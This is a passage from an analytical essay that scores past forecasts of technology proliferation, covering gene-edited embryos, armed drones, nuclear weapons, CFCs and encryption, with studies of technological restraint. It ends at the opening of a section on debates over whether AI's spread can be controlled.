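Demand is also small, because most couples at risk can have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. If one parent has a single copy of a harmful dominant gene, each embryo has a one in two chance of inheriting it. With eight embryos, the chance that all of them carry it is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. Every embryo is certain to be affected only in very rare cases, such as when both parents have two copies of a harmful variant. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely describes the people editing would help as "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction", in the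 words of TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*.

Many couples get few embryos from IVF. Ian Watts, a Californian engineer with an inherited nerve disease, and his partner had three rounds and got eight chromosomally normal embryos, three of them free of the mutation. They want three or four children, and not every embryo becomes a baby. For a couple like this, perfect editing could on average double the number of usable embryos. That would help, but an extra round of IVF offers much the same benefit without the risk of damaging a child's DNA.

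Supporters say that editing might eventually cost about $5,000 per embryo, compared with $2 million or more for some treatments of patients' somatic cells. Embryo screening, which is already on sale, is a fairer comparison than those treatments. Editing would have a larger market if parents wanted it for traits such as intelligence, which depend on thousands of genes. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute in London thinks editing could be promising for disease if researchers prove it safe, but he calls attempts at such enhancement very unreliable.

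There is also good evidence that many scientists object mainly to the timing. The 2015 summit's statement opposed clinical use "unless and until" certain conditions were met, and the moratorium proposed in 2025 would end after ten years. The methods are improving. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and in 2025 doctors used it to treat a baby with a dangerous metabolic disease. In 2026 two studies reported using it to edit human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier. She told Hunt that the new work "restores the possibility" of using it in IVF. Significant obstacles remain, and most scientists still think it is too early to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

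Some people have concluded that control is hopeless. The Adam Smith Institute's post ends its case with "Since we can't stop it, we might as well embrace it." Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, strongly opposes the companies but also said that they cannot be stopped. Two of the original three companies had already stopped, though because of a lack of money and a quarrel, and Tie had founded another within months. Urnov may be right that investors will keep funding the research, but that does not mean anyone will get permission to make a gene-edited baby, or will make one without permission.

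The existing rule has held well as a ban on heritable genome editing for now, but it looks much weaker as a permanent ban, since many of the scientists who defend it would accept edited children if the method became safe. A few births under a regulator's supervision in the late 2030s would support Venter's claim that the technology was inevitable, but would count against his claim that nobody could regulate it. Births at a foreign clinic that had chosen its country for its weak rules would support both claims. R. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, fears this kind of "genome-editing tourism" most. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes a proposal by Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson in the medical journal *JAMA* for enforceable international standards before clinical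 use begins. Those standards would have to cover the countries that still have no clear prohibition.

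## Armed drones, 2001 to 2026

Armed drones spread much as most forecasters expected, and the best-known sceptics were largely wrong. Only three states had them before 2011. By March 2025, 48 states operated the larger kind, and hundreds of armed groups had carried out drone attacks, often with small drones. Several governments were eager to sell, and no norm against owning armed drones deterred buyers the way a norm limited the use of edited embryos.

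A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board. Armed drones range from aircraft as big as a light plane, which can circle for a day and fire several missiles, to shop-bought quadcopters that carry a single grenade. A forecast that is accurate for the large aircraft may be wrong for the quadcopters, so each kind needs its own score.

### The first owners and the warnings

Most of the early forecasts were about medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which fly for many hours, controlled by a crew on the ground, and return to base after firing. The United States tested an armed version of its Predator in early 2001 and first used it in Afghanistan that November. Palestinians reported Israeli drone strikes from 2004, though Israeli officials did not admit to any until 2022. Britain carried out its first strike in 2008 with the Predator's larger successor, the American-made Reaper. These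 dates are from *States operating armed MALE drones* (2025), a country-by-country list by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK. DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020) reports American researchers' finding that no more than three countries had armed drones before 2011.

In *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* (2014), Zenko and Kreps counted five countries that had developed armed drones: China, Iran and the three early users. They made a conditional forecast, urging the Obama administration to limit its own sale and use of armed drones "lest these weapons proliferate". They also noted that India hoped to mass-produce combat drones. India abandoned its main project in January 2024, after more than a decade of work, and is waiting for American drones due in 2029.

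Other forecasters attached no condition. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017) stated, "Further drone proliferation is inevitable," and counted more than 30 nations that had armed drones or were developing them. This forecast was easy to get right, because one new owner would have been enough. In 2021 the political scientist Michael Horowitz named a cause, saying that armed drone proliferation was "inevitable because of Chinese exports", according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. Armed drones did spread, but he was mostly wrong about the cause, since Turkey soon supplied far more new owners than China did.

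### The case against rapid spread

Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, challenged the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. They examined surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. They argued that all three were hard to build and hard to use well.

France was the sceptics' best example of how hard drones were to build. It had one of the world's most advanced arms industries and had paid for several programmes since the late 1990s, but they all failed, and in 2013 it decided to buy Reapers. The Diplomat's *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016) argued that using drones was no easier. A single Reaper needed 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, communications satellites, and a command network that could use its pictures to direct attacks.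 The article concluded that "the use of drone strikes will not proliferate".

A month later, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) quoted a more careful version from their article. Drones of various types would continue to spread, but "only the most advanced and wealthiest countries" would have ones effective enough to change the world balance of power. Iraq, Nigeria and Pakistan had already carried out drone strikes, but the two authors thought a few attacks on easy targets proved little, and Iraq's first strike had killed its own soldiers. They also wrote that Turkey had not yet produced its own version of the Predator. But the Turkish army had received its first six Bayraktar TB2s that March, and by September it was using them against Kurdish fighters.

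An earlier draft was more cautious about timing, concluding that drone warfare was unlikely to spread quickly "at least in the short term" (quoted in Anderson 2014, *Readings*). Anderson, a law professor, expected most states to buy drones rather than build them, and to depend on the seller for the network that made them useful. His forecast was closer than the draft's to what happened.

In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) accepted that drones were spreading and asked what difference this would make. They limited their answer to "current-generation" drones, which they expected to be useful against terrorists, to help autocrats repress their own people, and to give militant groups a cheap precision weapon. They expected little effect in wars between states, because drones that flew low and slowly were easy to shoot down.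 They also thought faster, stealthier or swarming drones might have a much larger effect in the longer run.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The main control on drone exports was the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement that now has 35 members. Its founders wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and they included unmanned aircraft because those could carry nuclear weapons too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains that a drone falls into Category I if it can fly at least 300 kilometres and carry at least 500 kilograms. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to export requests in this category. The agreement is not legally binding, and each member decides whether to approve a sale.

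The United States treated the Reaper as a Category I system under the Missile Technology Control Regime and refused to sell it to most countries that asked. China does not belong to the regime. By the end of 2015 Iraq, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had Chinese drones, and Egypt and Jordan got them in 2016. Horowitz told The Cipher Brief that American restraint had created openings for China to build military ties with U.S. partners such as Jordan.

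CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) attributes competition from both China and Turkey to the same restraint. Turkey tried to buy Reapers, so the American refusal probably gave it a stronger reason to build its own drones. But Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997, and it could export the TB2 within the rules because the drone carries only about 150 kilograms. Turkey's larger Akinci can carry more than a tonne, yet Turkey has delivered it to Mali, Burkina Faso and several other countries. The regime was therefore weak both because China was outside it and because a member could sell small drones freely and large ones if it chose to.

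American officials began to argue that the rules were out of date. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* gives a State Department official's argument that many drones met the 1980s definition but did not pose the nuclear threat the regime was meant to prevent. Washington then loosened its reading of the rules in stages. In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they flew no faster than 800 kilometres an hour, which removed the presumption of denial for them. The Biden administration kept this policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

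On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, as it does exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reports that the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. By then Saudi Arabia had owned Chinese drones for about ten years and had signed a large contract for Akincis.

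The United States had not regained much of the market after the 2020 change. CNAS counted 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%.

### How 48 states came to have large armed drones

Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* counted at least ten states with armed drones in February 2016. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) listed 26 states with medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones, 11 of which had used them for cross-border strikes. In 2016, Gilli and Gilli had named only the United States, Britain and Russia as having carried out such strikes. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counts 48 states with armed drones, 23 of which got their first ones from Turkey.

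The figure of 48 is approximate. It includes Somalia and Libya, where foreign forces may own and fly the drones, and Turkmenistan, which may have bought its TB2s for prestige. The group's list omits Ukraine, which has used TB2s against Russia. It also leaves out drones that destroy themselves when they attack. Rogers (2024), in *De Gruyter Handbook of Drone Warfare*, uses a much wider definition and finds at least 113 countries with access to weaponised drone technology.

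Gilli and Gilli were right that building a good drone is hard. India and Indonesia both gave up on their own designs after years of work. But states could buy drones instead. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or about $16 million per aircraft. Canada's contract for 11 SkyGuardians, a newer relative of the Reaper, comes to about $164 million per aircraft. The packages differ and the American drone can do much more, but a government that mainly wants to attack lightly armed rebels may not need the extra capability.

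Sellers also supplied much of the organisation that the two sceptics thought poor countries would lack. Turkey, for example, trained foreign crews. Azerbaijan used TB2s in its 2020 war with Armenia within months of ordering them, which suggests that Turkish contractors may have flown them. Crews control a basic TB2 by radio from a ground station, so it does not need a satellite. The radio link limits its range, but that range is enough for many wars inside one country.

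Some buyers had the trouble that Gilli and Gilli predicted. Only one of Iraq's Chinese drones was working in 2019, according to an American military report, and Jordan was so disappointed with its six that it tried to sell them. Other countries kept buying drones despite these failures. Of 84 transfers of armed and unarmed military drones to Africa since 1995, 51 took place after the start of 2020.

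The consequences have been worst in civil wars. In December 2023 a Nigerian drone killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival, and strikes in Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso have also killed many civilians. In *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (2025), Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue that drones have made such wars longer, deadlier and harder to end.

### Small drones and one-way attacks

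Small drones spread differently. An armed group could buy a camera drone from a shop, or order the parts, and attach an explosive. No exporter had to approve an arms sale, and the aircraft were far below the regime's limits on range and payload.

Gilli and Gilli thought armed groups would have little use for drones because mortars and car bombs were much more cost-effective. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann disagreed, noting that the Islamic State had killed two Kurdish soldiers with a cheap drone in October 2016. *A World of Proliferated Drones* (Sayler, 2015) had already included hobbyist drones as one of four classes that governments should watch.

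ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (December 2025) counted 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. ACLED, which collects data on political violence, includes gangs and local militias, so many of these groups are probably small. Rogers puts the number of non-state actors with access to armed drones at only 65. But drone use has clearly grown in individual countries. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) describes how armed groups in Myanmar build and modify drones with commercial parts and published instructions.

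The forecasts that considered small drones were mostly about terrorists and insurgents, and missed how heavily states would come to rely on them. According to *Teaching Humans in the Loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), Ukraine made almost no drones in 2022 and was on course to make seven million in 2026, and drones account for up to 80% of casualties. Many of Ukraine's drones are first-person-view models, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a soldier or vehicle. In 2016 Horowitz and his co-authors expected small drones to matter in wars between states once armies could coordinate them in swarms, and their example was an American military model launched from fighter jets. Ukraine's drones are mostly much simpler, and each usually has its own pilot.

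Skill still matters with cheap drones. Matlack and Gill cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability account for up to 80% of a mission's success. Gilli and Gilli were right to stress training, but they underestimated how fast a country at war could provide it.

Long-range one-way drones are a third class and are closer to slow cruise missiles. Iran, which is outside the control regime, has supplied them to Russia, Hezbollah and the Houthis in Yemen. A typical Iranian Shahed-136 can fly well over 300 kilometres but carries only about 50 kilograms of explosive, so it would not be a Category I system even if Iran were a member. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that existing agreements cover only parts of the problem and no binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones.

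China might be able to restrict small drones because its factories dominate the supply of parts, but it has used this power to favour some buyers over others. RUSI (2025), a British defence research institute, reports that China withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio in December 2024 and steered production towards Russia and away from Ukraine. Ukraine's drone output has grown anyway.

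### The scores by class

| Class | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Large reusable drones | Gilli and Gilli, 2016: drone strikes will not proliferate | Failed |
| Large reusable drones | CNAS, 2017: further spread is inevitable | Came true |
| Large reusable drones | Horowitz and colleagues, 2016: little effect on wars between states | Came true in part |
| Loitering munitions | Gilli and Gilli, 2016: too hard to build and use to spread quickly | Failed |
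| Small adapted drones | Gilli and Gilli, 2016: armed groups have more cost-effective weapons | Failed |
| Small adapted drones | Horowitz and colleagues, 2016: useful to armed groups | Came true |

The third verdict is the most debatable. Large drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020, which counts against the forecast, but Armenia's air defences were weak, and the forecast was about how drones would fare against strong ones. Gilli and Gilli can also still defend their narrower claim that drones would not change the world balance of power. Burkina Faso's TB2s, for example, have not changed it. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), which they wrote with three co-authors, makes a related argument. But a government that relied in 2016 on the claim that drone strikes would not proliferate would have been unprepared for their spread over the next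 decade.

In a later review also called *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer concludes that his 2014 study was largely right to expect "strategic" drones to spread little and "tactical" ones to spread widely, but admits that he did not foresee the new exporters. Whether his main forecast succeeded depends on whether the TB2 is classed as strategic or tactical, since it is much less capable than a Reaper but has done much the same job for many of its owners.

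Zenko and Kreps's warning is harder to judge because the United States followed only half of their advice, selling few armed drones but continuing to use its own widely. The weapons spread anyway, so limiting American sales was not enough to stop them. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* likewise concludes that export limits did not significantly slow the spread, because buyers could turn to China or Israel. The draft by Gilli and Gilli had recommended the opposite policy, selling more freely so that competitors would not emerge. That might have preserved American influence over how buyers used their drones, but it would also have given more buyers armed drones sooner.

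Neither policy tests whether the main suppliers could have contained large drones by acting together. That would have required agreement among the United States, Israel and China in the early 2010s, and soon afterwards Turkey as well. They never made such an agreement, so the record shows only that one seller's refusal failed to contain the drones.

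## What separated the controlled technologies from the uncontrolled ones

No single obstacle decided which technologies spread. Most states that had chemical weapons gave them up, although any country with a chemical industry can make them. Large armed drones spread to 48 states despite costing millions of dollars each. The table below lists the main forecasts that have a clear verdict, along with the controls of the time and the outcome.

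| Technology | Forecast | Verdict | Control used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Kennedy, 1960: 10 to 20 nations with a "nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 | Failed | American alliances, no treaty yet | One new nuclear state |
| Nuclear weapons | Lugar's respondents, 2005: six new nuclear states by about 2025 (median) | Failed | Treaty, inspections, export rules, sanctions, alliances | One new nuclear state |
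| CFCs | Car makers, 1993: a new refrigerant will add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car | Failed | Montreal Protocol | $40 to $400 by the estimates of 1997 |
| Biological weapons | US commission, 2008: a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction is more likely than not by the end of 2013 | Failed | Treaty without inspectors | No such attack |
| Encryption | Hughes, 1993: it will spread over the whole globe | Came true | Export limits, key escrow | In almost every phone and browser |
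| Human cloning | Antinori and Zavos, 2001: a cloned baby by January 2003 | Failed | National bans, career penalties | No confirmed cloned child |
| Edited babies | Venter, 2015: human germline engineering is inevitable | Came true | National bans, professional norm | Three children from one experiment |
| Edited babies | Expectation after the first births, 2018: others will soon follow | Failed | Stricter bans, prison for He Jiankui | No documented successor |
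| Large armed drones | CNAS, 2017: further spread is inevitable | Came true | Export agreement, American refusals to sell | 48 states by March 2025 |
| Small armed drones | Horowitz and colleagues, 2016: armed groups will find them useful | Came true | Almost none | 469 groups attacked with drones in five years |

Chemical weapons belong in the comparison, but they have no row because the forecasts about them were too vague or conditional. The CFC row covers the cost of control because there was no clear forecast of unstoppable growth. Adding the rows up into a success rate would be misleading, since a wrong estimate of the price of a car is very different from a wrong count of nuclear states.

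### Seven possible explanations

A detectable bottleneck helps in controlling a weapon, but control can work without one. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors and exporters could monitor. Chemical weapons had no comparable bottleneck, because their ingredients are common in industry, yet most of their owners gave them up.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a more exact account of what inspectors can watch. It considers how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If the uses look alike, a treaty needs intrusive inspections. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections expose many unrelated secrets. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart but isolated from the rest of the economy, so states could let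 inspectors in without exposing many unrelated secrets. Drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology are widely used, and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe find only one arms control agreement in this group, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

Their theory explains which treaties have inspectors better than it explains restraint. Outside the nuclear field, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists only two major agreements since the Second World War that required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that states have since abandoned. The number of suspected biological weapons programmes fell without any inspections. Technical obstacles were only part of the difficulty of inspecting biology. *AI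 Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap between peaceful and military work. According to an article in War on the Rocks, ordinary political disputes, including one over export controls, also contributed to the failure of the talks.

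Weak demand is a good explanation for why human cloning didn't spread, since infertile couples and medical researchers both had better options. It doesn't explain the control of CFCs, because demand for them was large and growing when governments agreed to cut production. Demand can also change after controls begin, as it did with encryption, which few people used until online shopping gave them a reason to.

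A substitute makes a difference only if users accept it. CFC users eventually had substitutes they could afford. Governments could have used crewed aircraft instead of drones, and armed groups already had mortars and car bombs, but both wanted drones anyway. The American government offered the Clipper chip in place of encryption that the police could not read, and hardly anyone bought it. The replacements for CFCs show that a substitute need not exist when control begins.

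Producers can reach an agreement more easily when there are few of them, but they still have to want one. Having few producers made the CFC negotiations simpler. Large armed drones also came from only a few sellers, but these were rivals, so a customer refused by one could go to another.

Encryption seems to have escaped control because software is easy to copy. Anyone can copy a program for free, whereas a country that copies a bomb design still has to make the fissile material. Gene-edited babies don't fit this explanation, because He Jiankui's method was also fairly easy to copy, yet nobody has documented anyone repeating it.

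In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts makes the related claim that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation, because by the time a technology is spreading, the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits. The cases in the table give this claim little support. Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, CFCs or edited babies, but governments did limit what came afterwards. Human cloning is the only technology in the table that nobody has demonstrated, and for most of the period biology was a bigger obstacle than regulation. The table is not a fair test of Heninger's claim, though, because people seldom make famous forecasts about the spread of technologies that regulators stopped early.

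Gene-edited babies are the best evidence that a norm backed by penalties can work, since He Jiankui lost his job and was imprisoned. Syria shows that a norm does not always prevent use, since Assad's forces used gas despite almost universal condemnation. CFCs show that control does not need much stigma, because the Montreal Protocol worked mainly through production limits and trade bans. Norms seem to restrain people who depend on those who uphold them for something such as a job, a licence or aid.

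Enforcement by a powerful state made a clear difference in South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up nuclear programmes under pressure from the United States because they depended on its protection. The United States could not contain encryption or large drones, since programmers in Europe did not depend on it in that way and drone buyers could turn to Turkey or China. Enforcement is weaker still between equally powerful states. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force states to honour an arms control agreement, so they generally rely on reciprocity, each keeping to the limits as long as the others do.

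### Maas's catalogue of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has looked for restraint far beyond these cases. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) he collects technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including some that many at the time thought inevitable. Several simply arrived late:

- Weavers had worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733.
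- English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
- Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years.
- Political or bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles.

Other technologies were abandoned after they had become plans or programmes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

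Maas has described a longer list of about 160 candidates, each with his own subjective rating of how strong the restraint was, and has said that many of them need much more analysis. Some of the published examples need it too. The flying shuttle was a missed idea rather than a case of restraint, because nobody decided against it. Maas credits treaties with ending the Vietnam-era weather-control programmes, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, after the press exposed the practice, and governments did not sign the treaty against such methods until 1977.

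The electric car is the most disputed example. Maas attributes its decline after the 1900s to culture, arguing that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, finds this deeply implausible and thinks the batteries were not good enough, noting that their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Batteries might have improved sooner if more people had bought electric cars, but it would take much more evidence to show that buyers' tastes mattered more than the cars' limited range.

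Maas is more persuasive about why people underestimate restraint. People remember new weapons and broken treaties more readily than weapons that nobody built. Historians who notice an abandoned project may assume that it could never have worked, and that its sponsors would have rushed to build it if they had thought it could. *Technologies in Decline*, a book about how societies give up technologies, describes a similar "innovation bias" among scholars, who have mostly studied how new things emerge.

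He also lists features that seem to have helped a country or institution hold back on its own: a long development path with an uncertain payoff, no profitable product along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. Human cloning had an uncertain payoff and public dislike. Armed drones had little of any of these features, since unarmed drones were already useful for surveillance. CFCs were profitable from the start, which may be why a few countries' bans on CFC spray cans were not enough and control required a treaty.

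Maas concludes that the record of restraint is better than people at the time often expected, and better than one would expect from rational interests. The nuclear forecasts of the 1960s support the first claim. The second is harder to accept, because many states that gave up the bomb seem to have judged, rationally, that they were better off without it.

### The AI Impacts case studies

Heninger has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials in more depth for AI Impacts' project on resisted temptations. His colleague Korzekwa (2023) summarises the results in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

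Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists long treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo with a paper in 2006, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments met more resistance. Researchers had planned two since 2010, but neither had taken place by March 2023, mainly because most climate scientists opposed the work and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal. Without experiments, nobody could show that geoengineering was safe, so large countries declined to act. A start-up released a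 few grams of sulphur from balloons over Mexico in 2022, so the restraint was stronger in universities than outside them.

Nuclear power is a better test because countries made different choices about the same technology. In the companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger reports that France got 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed all of its plants after a referendum in 1987, and its voters rejected new ones by 94% in 2011. The United States never banned nuclear power, but reactors started there in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much, largely because safety rules were stricter and kept changing. According to an economic study that Heninger cites, closing half of Germany's plants cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused some 1,100 early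 deaths a year from air pollution. It saved $0.2 billion by reducing waste and accident risk, by the same study's estimate.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought the Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, and the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimates one to eight months. The first Covid challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines. PharmaVoice reports about 30 new challenge trials a year, or 2% of all infectious-disease trials, and says the number is rising, so Heninger's description of them as "regulated into almost non-existence" is too strong.

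Korzekwa concludes from the three cases that social norms are powerful when they back an enforceable rule. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators, for example, might not survive the scandal. Korzekwa also concludes that regulators tend to refuse approval, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful, and that scientists have the most influence early, while a field is small enough for one respected person to change it.

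He also argues that limiting use slows improvement. The cost of a product usually falls by a constant fraction each time total output doubles. If that fraction were 20%, ten doublings would bring the cost down to about 11% of its starting level, but an industry that stopped after two would only get it down to 64%. Nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when its costs began to rise, and high costs became another reason not to build reactors.

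Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone in these cases was really tempted. Most of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to the company or government that had to act. Pfizer would have earned little extra from an earlier vaccine, and Heninger estimates that a single large country's net gain from geoengineering would be closer to $10 billion a year than $1 trillion. These sums are still large, but they are much weaker evidence of sacrifice than the worldwide totals.

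### Objections to the comparison

This comparison covers nine technologies, counting chemical and biological weapons as two and large and small drones as two. If each of the seven conditions is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and nine technologies can cover at most nine of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. Nuclear weapons had a bottleneck and were expensive to copy, most countries had little demand for them, and a superpower was willing to punish some of the countries that did want them. We therefore can't tell from their history which of these conditions would have been enough to limit their spread.

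Comparisons within one technology partly answer this objection, because the physics or biology is roughly the same in each case. Neither France nor Italy had much oil, and both could buy or build nuclear reactors. The French government announced its programme without a public or parliamentary debate, while Italy held referendums soon after Chernobyl and Fukushima. That makes politics a likelier cause of the difference than engineering. France and Italy differ in other ways too, but those differences are easier to list than the differences between technologies as unlike as warheads and refrigerators.

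AI Impacts finds candidate cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then picks a promising one. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it cannot show how often it happens. Even if all of Maas's 160 candidates proved genuine, people would have held back from 80% of the dangerous or controversial technologies they seriously considered if there were 200 of them, but only 1.6% if there were 10,000. Nobody knows the total. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons as plausible cases of resistance, but its researchers had not investigated them.

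People who list successful controls can also overlook how badly some controls failed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* counts biological weapons and anti-missile systems among arms control's successes, though it adds that even the successes have limits. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty for about two decades, and the United States withdrew from the anti-missile treaty in 2002. Maas replies that the opposite error is at least as common, because people forget the weapons that nobody built. Both errors occur, but no one has measured which is larger.

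A better remedy is to choose the technologies before looking at the outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon, or to deliver one, since about 1760. They found 24 and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components and supporting technologies, such as semiconductors and satellite navigation. Including these would have made their theory look stronger, but the absence of treaties would have proved little because hardly any government had wanted to limit such things. Their list includes only technologies that states put into service, so it leaves out the abandoned projects that interest Maas most.

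Some technologies may have been unattractive even without controls. It is hard to think of a target that would have required Teller's 10-gigaton bomb. Maas would answer that such judgements come too easily in hindsight. A better test is whether there was evidence of demand before the decision, such as budgets, orders or paying customers. South Korea had arranged to buy a French plutonium plant before it gave in to American pressure, and Chinese foam makers were buying CFC-11 until the authorities stopped them. Boisselier's claimed list of cloning customers is much weaker evidence. A forecast of spread is wrong whether controls stopped the technology or nobody wanted it, but only the cases with strong evidence of demand show that a control worked.

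The last objection is that many controls only delay a technology. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) counts American export controls on encryption as a success because they slowed its spread to hostile states. It offers no evidence for this, and the controls slowed ordinary commercial use much more than they hindered major powers. The controls partly succeeded in delaying encryption, but it still spread, as forecast.

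Delaying a technology can prevent it if the reason for wanting it disappears in the meantime. Sweden postponed its decision on the bomb until it had largely lost interest, and medical researchers found another source of stem cells before human cloning worked. If an acceptable alternative has a 10% chance of turning up each year, a ten-year delay gives about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that one arrives in time. Delay made encryption harder to control, because demand grew every year as commerce moved online.

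### A combination that fits the cases

Control largely held where most potential users were willing to accept the drawbacks of doing without the technology, and where most of the others depended on someone able and willing to penalise them. This pattern is consistent with all nine technologies. South Korea needed American troops, CFC producers needed export markets, and embryologists need licences and posts. Users of encryption and armed drones wanted them badly and thought the alternatives worse, and many could get them without anyone's permission. The pattern also fits the exceptions among the controlled technologies. Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to endure sanctions, and the Soviet Union answered to nobody for its biological programme.

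The inference is weak, mainly because it is much easier to judge afterwards what users would tolerate. Someone applying the same rule in advance could have misjudged three of the nine. In 1980 industry saw no acceptable substitute for CFCs, in 1989 Webster described chemical weapons as cheap and increasingly sought after, and in 1996 few people seemed to want encryption.

The comparison also does not show that penalties are necessary, because willingness to do without the technology alone separates the controlled cases from the uncontrolled ones. The evidence for penalties comes from single episodes, such as the closure of Taiwan's reactor. These episodes make it likely that penalties can stop a few determined holdouts, but not that they could contain a technology most users badly want.

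## The same forecast about AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several well-known writers have argued that nobody can keep dangerous AI from spreading. Others have responded with examples of technologies that governments restrained. Both sides cite history and get some of it wrong. They also use "AI will spread" for at least three different claims: that dangerous capabilities will reach everyone, that no developer will hold back while its rivals continue, and that governments cannot control the inputs, especially chips.

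### Suleyman's law

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the broadest forecast in the 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. In the opening chapter, which Porchlight Books reprints, he writes that almost every foundational technology follows a "single, seemingly immutable law": it gets cheaper and easier to use, and then it spreads everywhere. He expects the same of AI and synthetic biology, and writes that containing them does not appear possible.

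SuperSummary's study guide *The Coming Wave* attributes the spread of technologies to a cycle in which demand attracts competitors, competition lowers prices, and lower prices create more demand. Suleyman's evidence includes 24 general-purpose technologies, from fire to the internet, all of which spread. But a technology had to transform whole societies to get on that list, which excluded any that stayed rare, so the list provides very little evidence about the chance that a new technology will spread. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI’s Wave*, a review of Suleyman's book, add that professional historians would find his picture of technological waves simplistic.

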